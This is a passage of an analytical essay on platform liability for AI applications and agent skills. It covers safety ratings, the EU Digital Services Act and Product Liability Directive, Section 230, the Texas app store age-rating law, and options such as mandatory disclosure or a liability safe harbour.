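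"Too much" in this model means spending more on checks than they are worth, not banning safe applications by mistake. Hua and Spier consider such mistakes separately and conclude that they justify at least as much platform liability. In their model, the platform's fee takes everything a safe developer would gain, so the platform loses that full amount with each mistaken ban and therefore checks less. A store with a fixed commission loses only its share of the price, and a free registry loses almost nothing. Both are more likely to ban too many safe applications, as in the example with 490 false alarms.

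Charging everyone more to cover the damage can also drive out the wrong developers. *Audited Auctions* (2026) describes this problem in online advertising, where a platform audits bidders and penalises those it finds harmful. In one example, a harmful bidder values a place at 2 and a beneficial one values it at 1. If the audits don't distinguish between them well enough, the beneficial bidder drops out first because it has less to gain. The rarer or less accurate the audits are, the larger the penalty needed to remove the harmful bidder. In the paper's example, the penalty has to be 20 times what that bidder would gain.

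### What European law makes of a low rating

A platform's safety ratings can be used as evidence against it. If the platform lists an application it rated 1 out of 4 and the application later steals someone's passwords, the victim can cite the rating as proof that the platform knew of the danger.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts a company from liability for material it hosts for others as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal. For damages claims, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the material or disables access to it. Whether a company that loses the exemption is liable depends on other laws.

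Under the Act, a platform doesn't lose the exemption just because it checks applications carefully and in good faith. But if those checks give it knowledge of an illegal application, it must remove the application or disable access to it to stay exempt. Vercel's practice of leaving malicious skills reachable behind a warning would probably be risky in Europe, because users can still access the skills.

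A low rating isn't always evidence of illegality. A skill that can delete a user's calendar may be lawful, so a platform can list it and disclose the risk without losing its liability exemption. It is less clear whether a flag that is right about one time in four counts as knowledge of illegality. Under the Act, general awareness that some hosted material is illegal doesn't count, but a report identifying the line of code that sends passwords to a stranger probably would. This gives platforms some reason to keep their findings vague.

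The exemption also doesn't cover information from the platform itself. If a platform labels a malicious application "safe", that label is the platform's own statement, even though the application comes from the developer.

European platforms have no general duty to monitor what they host. Hua and Spier cite earlier researchers who argued that the EU's liability exemptions give platforms "perverse incentives" not to monitor. EU law also protects platforms that check content in good faith, which reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof argues for a narrower exemption because hosting companies now have sophisticated moderation systems.

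The largest platforms have less freedom to avoid looking for risks. Every year, platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large" must assess the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal material and harm to children. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request, so the Commission may see findings that users don't.

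### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now*. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

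The developer is liable first. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. A platform that merely connects consumers with sellers is liable only if two conditions are both met. The first is that it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the product came from the platform or from a seller under its control. The second is that it did not name a responsible business in the EU or the product's supplier within a month of the victim's request.

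These conditions don't depend on the platform's safety findings. They give the platform a reason to know who its developers are, to require a responsible business in the EU, and to avoid making other companies' applications look like its own. A "tested by the platform" badge is probably safer in this respect than one that presents the application under the platform's brand.

Hiding a low rating does not reliably protect a platform in court. If a victim has a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A platform that fears being sued may ban a low-rated application or decide not to record ratings.

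The directive leaves out many harms that AI applications cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. A leak of 300 million chat messages neither destroys nor corrupts them, so the victims would have to rely mainly on other laws, such as data protection law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and this exclusion probably applies to many agent skills.

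### Section 230 and marketplace cases

In American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for digital content created by their participants. Hua and Spier mention a class action against Google by users who had lost money to a deceptive advertiser of mobile phone services. The court dismissed it under Section 230.

Since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, courts have generally applied Section 230 even when the platform knew about the content. Where it protects a platform from claims about an application, an internal low rating therefore matters less than it would in Europe. But a safety badge is the platform's own statement, and the TRUSTe case shows that regulators may act when a certifier misrepresents its checks. Under Section 230, a platform can therefore ban applications, disclose its ratings or do nothing, though saying little has a slight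 advantage.

Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is strictly liable for defective products that other companies sell on its site. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that it wasn't, because Amazon wasn't a traditional seller. A California court held Amazon strictly liable in 2020 for a laptop battery it had stored and shipped, and another did so in 2021 for a hoverboard that the seller had shipped itself. The 2021 court called Amazon "instrumental" in the sale and well placed to prevent accidents at reasonable cost.

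Kreiczer-Levy (2021), in *The Duties of Online Marketplaces*, criticises courts for either forcing platforms into legal categories that don't fit or exempting them from duties entirely. AI applications make classification harder because they can resemble both content and products. If a chatbot told a teenager to stay in her room for a month, the platform's lawyer would call the reply content, while the family's lawyer would call the chatbot a defective product.

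If courts made app stores strictly liable, as the California courts did with Amazon, a store would be liable whether or not it knew of the danger, so it would have reason to check applications and ban the worst. If liability depended on carelessness, a record of low ratings would help the victim's case, so a store might ban low-rated applications or avoid rating them. Van Loo and Spier argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) that economics no longer justifies broadly protecting platforms from liability, partly because they can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm.

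### Age ratings in Texas

Laws on children's use of app stores come closer to requiring safety labels. The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify users' ages and link children's accounts to a parent's. Children need a parent's permission to download apps or buy anything in them, and developers must give their apps age ratings, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. When a store asks for permission, it must show the parent the rating and describe how the app would use personal data. *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law* reports that Utah and Louisiana have passed versions of the same law.

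A federal judge blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. An appeals court temporarily lifted the block on 28 May 2026, according to *Appeals Court Pauses Injunction on Texas' App Store Law* (2026), a statement by CCIA, the industry group that had challenged the law. On 4 June, the court kept the block lifted for the length of the appeal. Totenberg and Martin (2026) reported on 6 July in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* that the Supreme Court had allowed the law to operate while the lawsuits continue.

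According to the Fifth Circuit's June 2026 order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton*, the developer sets the rating, and the store isn't liable for a wrong rating if it relied on it in good faith. The developer isn't liable either if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith.

A store that never tests a companion app rated 4+ can pass on the rating in good faith. If its own reviewer finds that the app talks about sex, the store can hardly claim to believe the rating. The law doesn't reward the store for finding this out or require it to publish what its reviewers find.

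The Texas law, the Digital Services Act and the Product Liability Directive do not require a platform to publish its own safety ratings of AI applications. The closest requirement is a Digital Services Act rule for marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. If such a marketplace learns that a product was illegal, it must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months, name the seller and explain how to seek redress. If it lacks contact details for some buyers, it must post the information publicly. The rule doesn't cover lawful but risky products, generally exempts small marketplaces, and requires a warning only after people have bought the product.

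### Three possible rules

Legislators who wanted to go further could set a minimum safety standard, make platforms publish their ratings, or make platforms liable but protect those that rate applications and disclose the results.

| | Minimum standard | Mandatory publication | Liability with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applications | Platform must ban them | Platform may list them with a low rating | Platform bans them if the safe harbour excludes them |
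| Lawful but risky applications | Banned if below the standard | Listed with a rating | Listed with a rating |
| Harm to outsiders | Prevented if the standard covers it | Little protection | Platform pays if the safe harbour excludes it |
| Platform's reason to check | The regulator's inspections | Weak, unless the law also requires checks | Avoiding damages |
| What the authorities must judge | Which risks are acceptable | Whether the platform published everything it knew | Whether the platform rated carefully |

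A minimum standard protects people who never read a label, as well as people harmed by someone else's application. It doesn't depend on victims discovering the harm and suing. It also works when the developer couldn't pay damages, provided the platform enforces it before listing the application.

The difficulty is choosing the standard. Hua and Spier doubt that regulators could set uniform safety standards, because platforms' businesses differ so much and the technology changes so fast. They quote eBay's warning that "one size fits all" rules can limit the tools platforms use against bad actors, though eBay has an obvious interest in lighter regulation. Requiring every application to keep strangers out of its database seems manageable. A fixed minimum rate for refusing dangerous requests could be out of date within months, and it could force a platform to remove a chatbot that suits a crime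 novelist.

Mandatory publication gives users information the platform already has, and lets people with little to lose choose a cheaper, riskier application. It would also show outsiders when a platform lists applications it rates badly. But it can lead the platform to run fewer checks, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's result on optional quality tests. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found a similar effect when companies have to pay to learn about the dangers of their own products.

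Suppose a developer's safety test is equally likely to go well or badly. The application earns $100,000 if users see a good result and $10,000 if they see a bad one. If the law requires developers to publish every result, users assume that an application without one is untested, and it earns $50,000. Testing then raises the developer's expected earnings from $50,000 to $55,000.

If publication is voluntary, users suspect that some developers are hiding bad results, so an application without a published result earns perhaps $45,000. A developer whose test goes badly can withhold the result and still earn that much. Testing then raises expected earnings by $27,500, to $72,500. A $20,000 test is therefore worth buying only if publication is voluntary.

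Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary publication can be better for society. Mandatory publication makes better use of existing information, but voluntary publication may produce enough extra good news to outweigh the bad news that companies hide. The choice makes no difference if companies fully compensate every victim, because buyers then don't need to worry about the risk, but people whose chats leak are far from fully compensated today.

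The companies Polinsky and Shavell discuss test their own products, whereas a platform tests other people's. But a platform that loses sales when it publishes a low rating has a similar reason to check less. It could also replace its four internal grades with a simple pass or fail, so that it has no detailed ratings to publish. Legislators could require the checks as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that companies should have to disclose what they know if the government could perfectly control how much testing companies do, but they doubt that it can. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

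In the United States, a platform might also challenge compulsory ratings as forced speech. A state could defend them with the reasoning in the Fifth Circuit's order on the Texas law. The judges thought the law regulated commercial speech at most, since an app listing proposes a transaction even when the app is free, so Texas needed to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its purpose. However, the judges were predicting the outcome of the appeal, and the ratings at issue were supplied by developers. A platform's own opinion about an application could raise different legal questions.

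**Liability with a safe harbour** uses what the platform knows without requiring a regulator to rate every application. It also removes the penalty for keeping records. In the first table, it is the only rule under which the platform's best option is to check every application and publish the results.

The safe harbour needs limits, however. In the earlier example, a second check flagged 187 applications again, of which 162 were unsafe. If labelling them shielded the platform from liability, it could earn $18,700 a year by listing them. The unsafe ones would do $324,000 of damage if users ignored the labels, while the 25 safe ones would be worth only $25,000 to users. The protection should therefore exclude applications that the platform has strong reason to think are malicious. It should also exclude harm to outsiders, because a label doesn't protect them.

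A platform might also try to qualify with careless ratings. The law could require it to publish its error rates and let independent auditors test them, but a court would still have to decide how much checking was enough. *Platform Safety* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares strict liability with a negligence rule, under which a platform that takes proper care doesn't owe damages. It finds that both rules lead platforms to take efficient precautions when consumers pay. Many app stores and skill registries charge users nothing, so the result doesn't cover them.

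Finally, liability works only if victims sue. If only one in six victims in the first example sued successfully, the platform would expect to pay about $67,000 without checking. Checking and banning would cost it about $74,000 in damages and lost income, so it would stop checking. Hua and Spier suggest that platform liability may need to be higher when the cost of suing discourages victims, but that it may not be worth having if the lawsuits cost more than the harm they prevent.
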